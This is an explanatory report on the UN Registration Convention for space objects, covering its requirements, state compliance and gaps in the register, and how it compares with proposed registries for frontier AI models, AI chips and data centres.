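# The 1975 Registration Convention as a precedent for AI model and compute registries

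## What does the Registration Convention require, and how does its register work?

The Registration Convention is a United Nations treaty under which states list the objects they launch into space and report them to a public register. Policymakers are interested in AI registries because companies develop powerful AI systems largely out of public view, and governments need to know that those systems exist and who is responsible for them before they can supervise them. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Laws often identify a frontier model by the size of its training run, the computation that produces the model. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model registry is a government database of AI models, their developers and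 facts relevant to safety. A compute registry records AI chips or data centres, their owners and sometimes their use. Policymakers can draw on half a century of experience with the Convention, a comparable arrangement for satellites and rockets.

### From a voluntary list to a treaty

States began registering space objects before any treaty required it. Part B of the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), known as Resolution 1721B, called on states that launch objects into orbit or beyond to send information "promptly" to the UN's committee on outer space. It also asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of that information. The resolution was not binding and did not specify what information states should send. The register opened in 1962. According to *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency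 of space* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018), the United States made the first submission, which covered 72 objects, and said it hoped other countries would follow. The Soviet Union, France, Japan and others later did.

The original idea was a single worldwide register at the UN. *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the General Assembly turned towards national registries in a declaration of December 1963, which used registration to settle which state has jurisdiction over a space object. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding treaty of space law, adopted the same rule but did not explain how states should register objects. To fill that gap, the Registration Convention kept the central register, made reporting to it compulsory for the parties, and made national registries the primary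 record.

Negotiations on the Convention began in 1962, according to *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a history page from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. The General Assembly adopted the text in November 1974, and the Convention opened for signature on 14 January 1975. It entered into force on 15 September 1976, when the United States deposited the fifth ratification.

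The 2026 version of *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*, in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl), lists 78 states as parties. The latest, Malaysia, joined in September 2025. Four international organisations, including the European Space Agency (ESA), have also accepted the Convention's obligations. The Convention has fewer parties than the related treaties. At the start of 2025, the United Nations' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) listed 76 parties to the Registration Convention, 100 to the Liability Convention and 116 to the Outer Space Treaty. States outside the Convention can still report voluntarily under Resolution 1721B. The UN Register, the official public record that UNOOSA keeps for the Secretary-General, therefore holds entries with two legal bases.

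### What Articles I to VI require

Article I of the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* defines who has to register. A launching State is a state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can have several launching States. If one country buys a launch on another's rocket from a third's territory, all three qualify. The article also counts component parts, the launch vehicle and the vehicle's parts as space objects, but states have interpreted this differently. The United States registers most of its spent rocket stages, while Russia registers only functioning objects.

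The word "procures" has caused more trouble, because private companies now buy most launches. Jakhu and colleagues hold that international law treats a company's space activities as those of its home state, so the home state becomes a launching State when the company buys a launch. But the United Kingdom denied in 2002 that it was the launching State for satellites of Inmarsat, a former international organisation that had become a British company. According to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study of practice in 46 states, officials from Spanish-speaking countries said that their version of the treaty has a verb meaning "promote" where the English has "procure".

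Under Article II, the launching State must enter the object in a national registry and tell the Secretary-General that the registry exists. If an object has several launching States, they must agree on which one will register it and become the State of registry. The Convention has no rule for cases where they cannot agree. In practice, the owner's state nearly always registers the object, rather than the launch provider's state. The officials UNOOSA interviewed gave several grounds for the choice: which state had licensed the activity, whose nationals owned or financed the satellite, and who had operational control. A few countries with launch sites had reluctantly registered foreign satellites so that the satellites would have a State of registry.

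This arrangement causes problems when a satellite is sold in orbit. Only a launching State can be a State of registry, so a country that had no part in the launch cannot, on a plain reading, take over the registration when one of its companies buys the satellite. Jakhu and colleagues think the buyer's state could declare itself a launching State, provided that no other state successfully objects. A sale can also leave a satellite registered twice. Azerbaijan bought the Earth-observation satellite SPOT-7 in orbit and registered it under Resolution 1721B in October 2015, and France registered it under the Convention a month later. In *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016), Di Pippo, then director of UNOOSA, counted 18 other objects with two registrations.

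Article III requires the Secretary-General to keep the UN Register and to give "full and open access" to the information in it. Article IV sets out what the State of registry must report about each object:

- the name of the launching State or States;
- a designator (in effect a name or code) or registration number;
- the date and the territory or location of launch;
- the basic orbital parameters, which are the nodal period (the time for one trip round the Earth, measured between crossings of the equator), the inclination (the tilt of the orbit against the equator), the apogee (the highest point) and the perigee (the lowest);
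- the general function of the object.

The list is short, partly because the drafters took it from what states were already sending voluntarily. The orbital figures describe the shape of an orbit but not where the object is on it at a given moment, and states do not regularly update them. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues conclude that the data help identify a satellite but are no use for preventing collisions. The article also does not specify when the state should measure the orbit, which matters for a satellite that manoeuvres after launch.

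States must report "as soon as practicable" after a launch. The Convention sets no fixed deadline and does not require advance notice. Governments have read the phrase to mean anything from days to years. Jakhu and colleagues argue that it reflects the communications and office procedures of the 1970s and should now mean hours or days, but the text does not oblige states to accept that reading.

The Convention requires even less reporting of later changes. A state must tell the UN when a registered object has left Earth orbit, but only "to the greatest extent feasible" and as soon as practicable. States may choose whether to report other changes, such as a new owner, a new orbit or a satellite that no longer works. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that states report changes of ownership and use common units and designators, and it asked UNOOSA to provide a standard form. These recommendations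 are not binding, although many states now follow them.

Under Article V, if a space object carries its designator or registration number, the State of registry must say so when it reports the object to the UN, which records the fact. The article does not require States to mark their objects.

Article VI applies when a country cannot use the register to identify an object that has damaged its property or appears dangerous. The country may ask the other parties for help, and they, particularly those with tracking equipment, must respond "to the greatest extent feasible". The requesting country must supply what information it can about the time, nature and circumstances of the event, and the parties concerned must agree on the terms of the assistance. The drafters evidently expected that some objects would be impossible to identify from registration records alone, and they relied on the few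 states with radars and telescopes to help identify them.

### What registration does in law

The most important legal effect of registration is jurisdiction. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state on whose registry an object appears "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over the object and any people aboard, so that state's law continues to apply in orbit, where no country has territory. If the object or a part of it comes down in another country, that country must return it to the State of registry. Only one launching State may register an object, because two registrations would give two states a claim to the same jurisdiction.

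The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching State liable for damage caused by a space object, whether or not that state has registered it. A launching State that lets a partner register the object remains a launching State. The convention covers loss of life, injury and property damage, both on Earth and in space, but a claimant must show fault for damage in space. According to UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025), one aim of registration is to let an injured country look up which state registered the object and direct its claim accordingly.

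The Registration Convention itself places no duty on companies. States are responsible for private activity under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires them to authorise and continuously supervise what their companies do in space. Many governments use the resulting licences to collect the facts they need for registration.

### National registries and the route to the UN

Article II lets each state decide what its national registry contains and the conditions under which it is kept, so registries vary considerably. One country in UNOOSA's study lists its satellites in an annex to its aircraft register. Some countries keep a supplementary registry for objects that their companies operate but for which the country is not a launching State. Belgium and the Netherlands have put their registries online, but Jakhu and colleagues found that outsiders can rarely consult the others directly.

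In the United States, three agencies oversee launches: the Department of Defense for national security, NASA for civil science and exploration, and the Department of Transportation for commercial flights. Each sends its information to the State Department, which has kept the official registry since 1977. The State Department combines the reports into one list and sends it to UNOOSA in a diplomatic note. The US military separately publishes a catalogue of everything it can track in orbit, down to objects 6 to 10 centimetres across, and adds objects without waiting for them to be registered.

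China set up its registry in 2001. Satellite owners register their satellites with the defence science and industry administration, and the authorities then have 60 days to notify the UN through the foreign ministry. Because the 60 days run from domestic registration, the rule does not by itself limit the time between launch and notification. Owners must also amend the entry within 60 days if the satellite changes orbit, breaks up, stops working or re-enters the atmosphere. But according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, China does not pass information about failures and re-entries on to the UN.

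ESA has the strictest rule of these three. Under a policy in force since March 2014, it must notify the UN within one month of a launch or a change in an object's status. ESA set this deadline itself, and the Convention would have allowed a much looser one. Mission managers must give the agency's legal department planned dates and orbits six months before launch, so most of the paperwork exists before the launch takes place. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as a rare example of a binding commitment to notify on time.

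Private companies cannot register space objects with the UN directly. UNOOSA accepts submissions only through a country's diplomatic mission or, exceptionally, from a designated office of an international organisation. If a satellite company or university submits information itself, UNOOSA treats the submission as invalid, leaves it out of the Register and directs the sender to the national contact point where one exists. Di Pippo reported invalid submissions for 24 objects in 2016, compared with two in 2006. So some operators were willing to register but did not know how, or had no national procedure to use.

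UNOOSA also looks for objects that no state has reported. Its Online Index, an unofficial searchable database dating from 2001, lists both registered and unregistered satellites and marks them in different colours. Staff find the unregistered ones in tracking catalogues, press reports and operators' websites. In 2026 UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* described the index as unavailable because of changes to the office's computer systems, though the official documents remained accessible.

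### One entry: North Korea's satellite of December 2012

North Korea joined the Convention in March 2009. It put a satellite into orbit on 12 December 2012, and its mission in Vienna sent the details to the Secretary-General 41 days later, on 22 January 2013. The UN Secretariat circulated the entry, which fits in a small table, as *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (United Nations, 2013).

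| Item under Article IV | North Korea's report |
|---|---|
| Launching State | Democratic People's Republic of Korea |
| Designator | Kwangmyongsong 3-2 |
| Date and place of launch | 12 December 2012, Sohae Space Centre |
| Nodal period | 95 minutes 25 seconds |
| Inclination | 97.4 degrees |
| Apogee | 584.9 km |
| Perigee | 492.5 km |
| General function | Earth observation satellite for surveying crops, forest resources and natural disasters |

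Anyone can check whether the reported heights and period are consistent. The time an object takes to circle the Earth is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². Adding the Earth's radius to the average of the two reported heights gives an a of about 6,917 km. The formula then gives 5,725 seconds, or 95 minutes 25 seconds, which matches the reported period. Countries with tracking equipment could also compare the figures with the object's actual orbit. No similar check exists for the last line of the table, because the same orbit may suit both a satellite that surveys crops and one that photographs military bases.

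The UN recorded the satellite's stated function, noting in a footnote that it had reproduced the data as received. By then the Security Council had condemned the launch for using ballistic missile technology and breaking earlier resolutions against North Korea. The Secretary-General registered the satellite anyway. In *Letter dated 22 February 2013 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, Ban (2013) explained to the Council that Article III required him to, and that registration, as a technical procedure, "does not confer legality or legitimacy" on the launch.

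Di Pippo writes that UNOOSA staff review submissions for technical validity, query apparent discrepancies with the sender and alert both states when two of them register the same object. They would presumably query North Korea if it submitted an impossible orbit. But the Convention gives the UN no power to investigate whether a satellite does what its owner says, to correct an entry against the state's wishes, or to refuse one that a party has properly submitted. Jakhu and colleagues call the Secretary-General's role "purely administrative". They add that the Convention has no procedure for settling disputes over registration, so South Korea could not have used it to contest North Korea's entry.

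## How well have states complied?

The UN Register contains only what states have reported, so researchers need a separate list of what is in orbit to measure compliance. Their main source is the US military's tracking catalogue, which does not depend on registration. They supplement it with published information and astronomers' observations. McDowell, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, has compiled an edited version of the Register since the 1990s as an independent check on the UN's records.

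In the most detailed study of compliance, Jakhu, McDowell and colleagues listed the satellites launched between October 1957 and December 2014 and looked for each one in the Register. They counted only payloads (the satellites and other craft that a rocket carries), not spent rocket stages or debris. Of 7,113 payloads, states had registered 6,728, or 94.6%, by July 2017. The study stopped at 2014 because many states take a year or two to report. Including launches up to April 2016 lowered the figure to 92%.

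The independent list is also incomplete. The US military catalogued five of its own secret satellites as debris, although observers have seen them manoeuvre. Another, from 1990, is missing from the catalogue and known only from rumour. The study leaves out any satellite that is missing from the catalogue and unseen by observers, so the true rate could be slightly lower.

### Why satellites go unregistered

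States had not registered 385 of the payloads. Jakhu and colleagues set aside 59 launched in 2014, which they regarded as merely late, and looked for a probable cause for each of the other 326. The United States owned 114 of these, China 34 and Russia (including the Soviet Union) 27. The published totals for the seven causes add up to 323, three short of 326.

| Probable cause | Satellites | Examples |
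|---|---|---|
| State thought the object did not need registering | 71 | US satellites that had re-entered before Resolution 1721B |
| Deliberate omission | 17 | Two Soviet space weapons tests in 1966 |
| Accidental omission | 71 | Eight US satellites launched in September 2013 |
| Dispute or confusion over which state was responsible | 51 | Satellites of INTELSAT and Inmarsat |
| State not taking part | 55 | Satellites of Iran, Singapore and Switzerland |
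| State taking part intermittently | 22 | Seven Italian satellites |
| No recent report from the state | 36 | Twelve Israeli satellites |

On these figures, states rarely try to hide a satellite's existence by leaving it off the Register. The 17 apparently deliberate omissions are about 5% of the cases in the table and 0.2% of all the payloads in the study. However, the authors inferred the motives themselves, and they were most likely to miss satellites that were well hidden.

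McDowell attributes most of the gaps to administrative oversight or confusion over which state should register. The table supports this only if long-standing neglect counts as oversight, because clear accidents make up less than a quarter of the cases. Another 113 satellites belong to states that were not taking part, reported only occasionally, or had not reported recently.

A later count gave similar overall results. McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* reports that states had registered 7,106 of the 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016, or 93.8%. An updated table of causes on McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 20 probably deliberate omissions and 140 accidental ones.

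### Satellites that no state would register

The disputes over responsibility involve few satellites, but some have lasted for decades. In 2002 New Skies Satellites, a company based in the Netherlands, acquired two communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, from the American company Lockheed Martin. The French company Arianespace launched them from French territory, and under the contract New Skies took delivery only once they were in orbit.

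The Dutch government accepted that it was responsible for the operation of the satellites under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. But it denied that it had to register them, because the Dutch company, New Skies, had not owned them at launch. Jakhu and colleagues reject this argument, noting that New Skies had arranged to buy both the satellites and their launch, and had described the satellites as its own in press releases at the time. In their view, the Netherlands had therefore procured the launch, whatever the contract said about delivery. The Dutch reading would also let companies keep their home state from becoming a launching State simply by writing delivery in orbit into their contracts.

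France was also a launching State, but it did not register the satellites either. McDowell assigns them to France in *Complications*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, reasoning that a launching State that did not want the responsibility should have made sure another State took it on. Several years later the Netherlands included both satellites in its national registry and informed the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which encourages States to publicise their space activities, but noted that it was not registering them with the UN. The Dutch notice therefore makes it possible to find out who operates the satellites, but the satellites still have no State of registry under the Convention.

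A larger group of unregistered satellites belonged to INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites and later became a private company. The United States, where INTELSAT had its headquarters, registered INTELSAT's satellites until 1981. INTELSAT never accepted the Convention's obligations, so it had no registry of its own. As a result, 28 satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 are unregistered. Jakhu and colleagues infer that the United States considered registration to be INTELSAT's responsibility alone. They suggest that the United States could register at least 15 of the satellites and work with France on the 13 that French rockets launched. Most of the satellites no longer work, but all were still in orbit when the study appeared.

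Some satellites remain unregistered even though no state has publicly refused to register them. France launched Protostar 1 in 2008 for the US subsidiary of a Bermuda-based company, and none of the governments involved registered it.

### Late and vague entries

A satellite counts as registered in these statistics even if the entry is years late or contains little information. Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually register a satellite within one to two years of launch, but that about 140 entries took ten years or more. The United States registered one secret military satellite, USA 72, after 24 years and left out the required orbital data.

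Part of the delay occurs at the UN. In July 2017, the public records listed only 35% of payloads launched in 2015 as registered, and 15% of those launched in 2016. UNOOSA then added recent American, Russian and Chinese data to its database, and by December only 60 of the 2016 payloads were still missing. Russia, for example, submitted its report on its April 2014 launches in July, and the UN published it in November.

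Small satellites cause a further delay. One rocket can release about 100 of them together, and Masson-Zwaan and colleagues report that operators may need weeks or months to work out which of the tracked objects is theirs. Until then they cannot give their government the correct orbit.

The orbital data are fairly complete. States supplied them for 92% of the 6,586 registered satellites that Jakhu and colleagues checked, and most entries agreed well with US tracking data. Many of the omissions are harmless, such as those for spacecraft that had left Earth orbit. But the United States accounted for 237 of the 545 missing orbits. For its classified satellites, it has also routinely reported the orbit that the rocket passed through on the way up rather than the one in which it released the satellite. Other errors look careless. Some US entries appear to give heights in nautical miles but label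 them as kilometres, and in at least one case officials seem to have forgotten to subtract the Earth's radius.

States are much less open about what their satellites do. Jakhu and colleagues call the requirement to state a satellite's general function the "most abused aspect of the Convention". The United States described a photographic reconnaissance satellite launched in August 2013 as a spacecraft for practical uses "such as weather or communications". China described a military reconnaissance satellite as a "remote sensing" satellite, which is accurate but leaves out its purpose. The Soviet Union used to say its military satellites were investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space.

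Most governments describe the function of their space objects in terms that satisfy the wording of Article IV but tell other countries almost nothing. One paper states that no party has ever described an object as having a military function, though its own examples suggest that this is slightly too strong. Russia now says that certain satellites carry out assignments for its Ministry of Defence, and France registered its Elisa satellites, which collect electronic intelligence, as listening satellites.

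States also fail to report what later happens to satellites. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test in January 2007, but did not tell the UN that the satellite was no longer in orbit or that the test had created debris. The United States shot down one of its own satellites the following year and reported that it had left orbit, but did not say why.

### Why the rate has fallen since 2023

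States have registered more satellites each year, but companies have increased their launches much faster. In November 2023, UNOOSA reported that states had registered 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites, or about 91%. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues put the share at about 90% in June 2024. By the end of that year, states had registered 18,123 of 20,339 satellites, or 89%, according to UNOOSA's annual report for 2024, *From Strategy to Action*. On its web page for the Register, UNOOSA reported about 88% in July 2025 and about 85% in early 2026.

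One of UNOOSA's figures does not fit this trend. In a September 2025 presentation, UNOOSA said that states had registered 19,928 of about 21,750 objects launched, or 91.5%. The launch total was probably out of date, because it implies that only about 1,400 satellites had been launched since the end of 2024, and more than 4,400 were launched in 2025 as a whole.

Figures for the whole of 2025 support the lower rate. UNOOSA reported a record 2,636 registrations for the year, 8% more than in 2024, when it announced its 2025 annual report, *Pulling Back the Curtain*. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* counts 4,526 payloads launched in 2025, and the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* counts 4,434, 65% more than in 2024. Adding the year's registrations and either launch count to UNOOSA's totals for the end of 2024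 gives a registration rate of about 84% at the end of 2025. The number of unregistered satellites rose from about 2,200 to about 4,000 over the year.

The registration rate most likely fell because launches jumped suddenly while registration took as long as usual. The industry association's figures imply that about 2,700 satellites were launched in 2024, close to the 2,636 that states registered in 2025. The two numbers would be close if satellites took about a year to reach the Register, as they often did in the earlier study. If that delay stays the same while launches rise by 65%, the backlog grows and the registration rate falls, even if no state has become slower or less willing to report.

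Large constellations, networks of hundreds or thousands of similar satellites, account for most of the jump. According to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*, SpaceX launched 85% of all spacecraft in 2025. Its Starlink internet network made up two-thirds of active satellites in orbit at the end of the year, according to an analysis by McDowell reported in Aviation Week. The worldwide registration rate therefore depends heavily on how quickly the United States files its reports. McDowell attributes 3,720 of the 2025 payloads to the United States, or about 310 a month, and each month of delay in registering them lowers the worldwide rate by more than one percentage point.

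UNOOSA also has a backlog. In February 2026 it listed 24 submissions it was still processing. Five of them, from China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Pakistan, had been on the same list the previous July. The list does not give the number of satellites in each submission, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the UN and how much to governments.

There is little sign that states are refusing to report. The United States, Russia and China all appear among the submissions in UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026), and the known disputes over responsibility involve dozens of satellites, not thousands. The 2026 registrations will be a better test. If delay is the main cause, they should rise sharply as satellites launched in 2025 are added to the Register. If they stay near 2,600, either governments and the UN cannot keep up or many satellites are not being reported at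 all. The overall rate may stay low either way, because McDowell had already counted another 3,244 payloads by late September 2026.

UNOOSA staff type the contents of diplomatic notes into a database, a paper-based process that the office has planned for some time to replace. UNOOSA intended to digitise the Register in 2024 and began developing an online platform that year, but in September 2025 it still listed modernising the Register as future work.

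The public has lost its easiest way to see which satellites are unregistered. The Online Index was still working on 25 February 2026, when Our World in Data copied its data for *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026), but by June the index was unavailable, with no date for its return.

### The case for the system, and proposals to improve it

Masson-Zwaan and colleagues conclude that registration "has functioned well so far". States have registered the great majority of satellites even though the Convention contains no penalties. By early 2017, 23 states had reported satellites voluntarily under Resolution 1721B, and nine of them had still not joined the Convention. Luxembourg registered 116 objects this way before it joined. The practice is also spreading. In 2024, 32 states submitted registrations, including Armenia, Ireland, Portugal and Qatar for the first time.

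States also sometimes register satellites long after launch. After McDowell published a first list of unregistered satellites in the 1990s, Canada and France registered all of theirs, and Spain and South Korea followed in 1996. McDowell does not show that the list caused this, but in 2023 UNOOSA likewise received registrations for old satellites after interviewing officials about their procedures.

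Jakhu and colleagues are more critical, calling the Convention only "moderately successful". They give more weight to late reports and misleading descriptions, which a registration rate does not capture. Many of their proposals address administrative failures. These proposals would require states to register old satellites retrospectively, give the main responsibility in disputed cases to the launch operator's state, and let outside experts alert UNOOSA to missing entries. The rule on launch operators would have settled the case of NSS-6 and NSS-7 by making France responsible for them. But it could also give jurisdiction over a satellite to a state with no connection to its owner, which is presumably why launch states rarely volunteer.

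In 2023, a working group of the UN's outer space committee suggested that states could publish their registration data for large satellite constellations on national websites while they wait for the UN to distribute it. This would help with the backlog at the UN, but not with governments that are slow to collect the data.

Masson-Zwaan and colleagues propose using market access as an incentive to register satellites. A country would let a foreign satellite company sell services there only if the relevant launching State had registered the company's satellites. The company would have a commercial reason to press its government to register them. This could work well for communications companies, which need customers in many countries. It would have no effect on military satellites, which have no customers. It could also punish companies for delays at the UN, unless the importing country accepted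 proof that the government had submitted its report.

Jakhu and colleagues also want an international system to verify what states report. Countries would pool images from civilian satellites at an international data centre. They would use Earth-observation satellites to monitor launch sites for preparations, and weather satellites with infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rising rocket. The main difficulty is timing, because a satellite in low orbit passes over a given site too rarely and a weather satellite in a high, fixed position takes an image only about every 15 minutes. Several countries would therefore have to combine their satellites to catch most launches.

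Such a system would make the world less dependent on the US military's catalogue, which leaves out or mislabels some American satellites. A neutral body could also name states that fail to register, and the authors expect this publicity to deter violations. But existing tracking already detects nearly all launches. States are most evasive about their satellites' purpose, and images of a launch site or an exhaust plume would rarely reveal it.

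## Who has proposed registries for AI, and do they draw on the Convention?

Researchers have proposed registries for AI models and for the chips used to train them. Most go further than the Registration Convention, which binds only states and contains no penalties. These proposals would put duties directly on companies and punish those that fail to register.

Four proposals are detailed enough to compare with the Convention. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued for registering models in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, developed the idea into a full design in *AI Model Registries*. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance*, an index of writing on the subject, lists a 2024 plan by Adam Jones for an international register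 of AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments monitor large data centres with the help of an international agency.

| Proposal | What goes on record | Who reports, and when | Who can see it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Models slightly more capable than GPT-4 | Developers, before deployment | Mainly governments | Ban on using unregistered models; penalties for deceptive disclosure |
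| McKernon and colleagues | Models above set thresholds | Developers, before public release, with updates twice a year | Approved officials; the public can check whether a model is registered | Fines; business users must check registration |
| Jones | AI chips, their owners and renters | Manufacturers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies, within about a week | Everyone, by default | Refundable deposits, national law, limits on chip sales |
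| Belfield | Large training runs and data-centre use | Developers before training; data centres continuously | Governments and auditors | Loss of access to advanced chips |

### Registries of models

Hadfield and colleagues argue that governments know only what AI companies choose to tell them. They want each country to set up a registry and require developers of large models to disclose to it, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model itself and the training files. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry.

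The commentary presents registration as a light measure that need not impose any other requirements on developers. But a developer could lose its registration for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, and nobody could then lawfully use its model. The agency would therefore have one of the main powers of a licensing body, though it could not use that power against a dangerous model that the developer had described accurately.

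McKernon and colleagues also reject licensing for now, because they think regulators do not yet know which safety standards to require. They suggest thresholds chosen to exclude every model released before 2024. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (tokens are small units of data, such as words or parts of words);
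- at least 10¹² active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model that it uses when running;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the training data mainly concern a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model has proved able to make dangerous work in such a field easier.

The first three conditions are stand-ins for what a model can do. The paper describes tests of dangerous capabilities as preferable, but considers those available in 2024 inadequate. It also predicts that the thresholds will need regular revision, because the computation required to reach a given level of performance was halving every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold two years later with between a sixth and an eighth of the computation, and would not have to register the new model under that condition.

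Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. The paper considers requiring registration earlier, since American drug companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticide makers must register before manufacture. It rejects this option because developers cannot yet report reliable test results during training, and many experimental models are never released. It accepts that a model could cause harm before release, for example if it were stolen or its developer lost control of it during testing, and says governments should eventually have access to information about models in development. Until then, a company could train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it.

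Developers release many versions of the same model, so one entry could cover a whole family. A developer would file a full new submission only when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training computation or training data, or when it released the version more than two years after first registering the family. For other versions, it would report only the name. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but the paper argues that these would burden companies without revealing much more about safety.

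An entry would contain far more than the five items that states report about a satellite. It would identify the company, and give the model's size and training computation to within 10% and the amount of training data to within 5%. It would also describe the model's design, hardware, security and safety tests, and how the developer monitors it after release.

Most of this would stay confidential, since the paper warns that publishing it could help competitors copy a model's design, show criminals how to misuse it, and encourage companies to race each other. However, anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. Businesses would need this because they would be legally required to check the models they use, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. The duty would probably work best between companies, according to the paper, since prosecuting every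 member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. The paper also proposes fining developers a percentage of annual turnover, because a fixed fine large enough to matter to a large technology company could ruin a small research team.

### Registries of chips and data centres

Jones proposes tracking hardware because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, while anyone can copy data and published algorithms. An international non-profit body called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, would keep the register. GPUs are the processors on which most developers train AI.

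The register would track each chip from manufacture to disposal. The manufacturer would give it an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, ideally a secret cryptographic key built into the chip, and send the details to the register. When a company sold the chip, both buyer and seller would normally confirm the transfer. Cloud companies would report who was renting their chips, and owners would report lost or destroyed chips. People who bought a few chips for video games would drop out of the register after the sale.

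Jones proposes encouraging accurate records with a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price. The manufacturer would pay it, and the register would return it to the current owner in five annual instalments, each worth $400 for a $40,000 chip. If nobody claimed an instalment, the authorities would know which chip to look for. The deposit might persuade a careless owner to keep the record up to date, but it would do little to deter someone determined to hide thousands of chips. Jones also proposes random checks and cutting off sales to repeat offenders.

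Unlike the two proposals for models, this register would be public by default. Jones thinks openness would make it harder to hide dangerous uses of chips and would help researchers, but acknowledges that thieves could use the data to find valuable shipments, and that a country might speed up its own AI programme if it learned how many chips a rival had.

Belfield is more concerned with how companies use their chips than with who owns them. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive regular, anonymised reports of chip use. One method is to send a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with a training run that its owner has not reported. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. Inspectors could later visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

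An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A further treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would start with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips, and would bar imports by countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each sensitive good covered by nuclear export controls. Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computation or across many scattered sites.

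Other proposals are much less specific. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies and found most vague. One was for a Global AI Observatory whose tasks would include keeping a registry of crucial AI systems. Another was a brief suggestion by the researcher Balwit that an international agency might run a registry of advanced chips.

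### What the law requires now

No government has adopted any of the four designs in full. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a register of frontier models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, or after the company knows that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks. In China, companies must file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people within ten working days of launching the service. According to McKernon and colleagues, the filing covers the provider's name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. California has no model registry, but since January 2026 it has required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report for each new release and to notify the state of serious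 safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027. US federal law does not require developers to register models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Which precedents the proposals use

No AI registry proposal appears to use the Registration Convention as its model. One search of a preprint archive and two of the wider web found none, but searches this limited could have missed one.

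*Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in the space industry, lists the Convention in a table of laws that affect space activities and AI, with the description "Requires states to register space objects." The survey's legal discussion is about AI on board spacecraft, such as who is liable if an onboard system makes an unexpected decision that contributes to an accident. It treats the Convention as part of the existing law on satellites and does not suggest registering AI models in the same way.

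Others have used the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a precedent for AI, without discussing registration. In 2020 Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in an essay that the treaty showed how rival powers could agree on rules for a new technology. Quartz reported that Harding admired the treaty's brevity. Its drafters kept to points governments could agree on, so they had rules in place before anyone landed on the Moon. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation replied that any such treaty becomes outdated, so governments also need a body that can revise the rules. Khan added that businesses already use algorithms everywhere, whereas few organisations had rockets in the 1960s.

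The history of registration partly supports both of them. The treaty's brief rule on registration gave later negotiators a principle to build on, which fits Harding's argument. But the Registration Convention, which supplied the procedure, entered into force almost nine years after the treaty did. A delay that long would be much more serious for AI, where McKernon and colleagues thought that even yearly updates would leave entries out of date.

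Maas and Villalobos cite Harding's argument when discussing how countries agree on norms. They mention no other space treaty in the main text, although they were looking for precedents that AI researchers had neglected. Two of their suggestions resemble the Convention quite closely: the International Maritime Organization's role in ship registration, and the database of national import and export reports kept under the treaty on trade in endangered species. A ship, like a satellite, comes under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. The wildlife database, like the Convention's register, depends on governments to submit their own information.

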